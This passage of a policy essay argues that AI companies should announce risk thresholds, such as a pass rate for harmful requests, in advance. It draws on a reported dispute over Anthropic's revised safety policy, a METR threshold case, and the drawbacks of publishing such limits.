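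Companies also want freedom to change their minds. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts an exchange between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Calvin complained that the third version of the company's safety policy had abandoned its commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. By Mowshowitz's account, Amodei defended the changes as necessary for flexibility.

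Immature measurement is a good reason not to impose one limit on every company, but a much weaker reason for a company to withhold its own limit until the results are in. Before testing, Fir could announce that it will not release the model if more than 1% of 10,000 harmful requests get through, and say what it will do if the model fails. It could change the limit later, with a public explanation. Announcing 1% would not make it the right figure, but security experts could object in time for Fir to change it, and everyone would notice if Fir raised it to 2% the week before a launch.

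Anthropic's research threshold shows some of these benefits. Because the company had specified a doubling in advance, METR could argue that the July models might have crossed the threshold, and Anthropic eventually had to tell investors that it had crossed it. A company would be unlikely to make a similar announcement about a risk going from "very low" to "low". The obligations that follow from crossing a threshold matter just as much, and Calvin complained that Anthropic had weakened those obligations.

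Publishing limits has two drawbacks. A company with a strict limit may lose business to one with a lax limit, and developers can train a model to pass a test whose questions they know. Fir can reduce the second problem by publishing the limit and the type of test while keeping the questions secret. The loss of business is harder for one company to solve, but the AI Office receives every signatory's framework and could publish the range of limits chosen for each risk without naming anyone. That would show whether Fir's 50% was unusually lenient.
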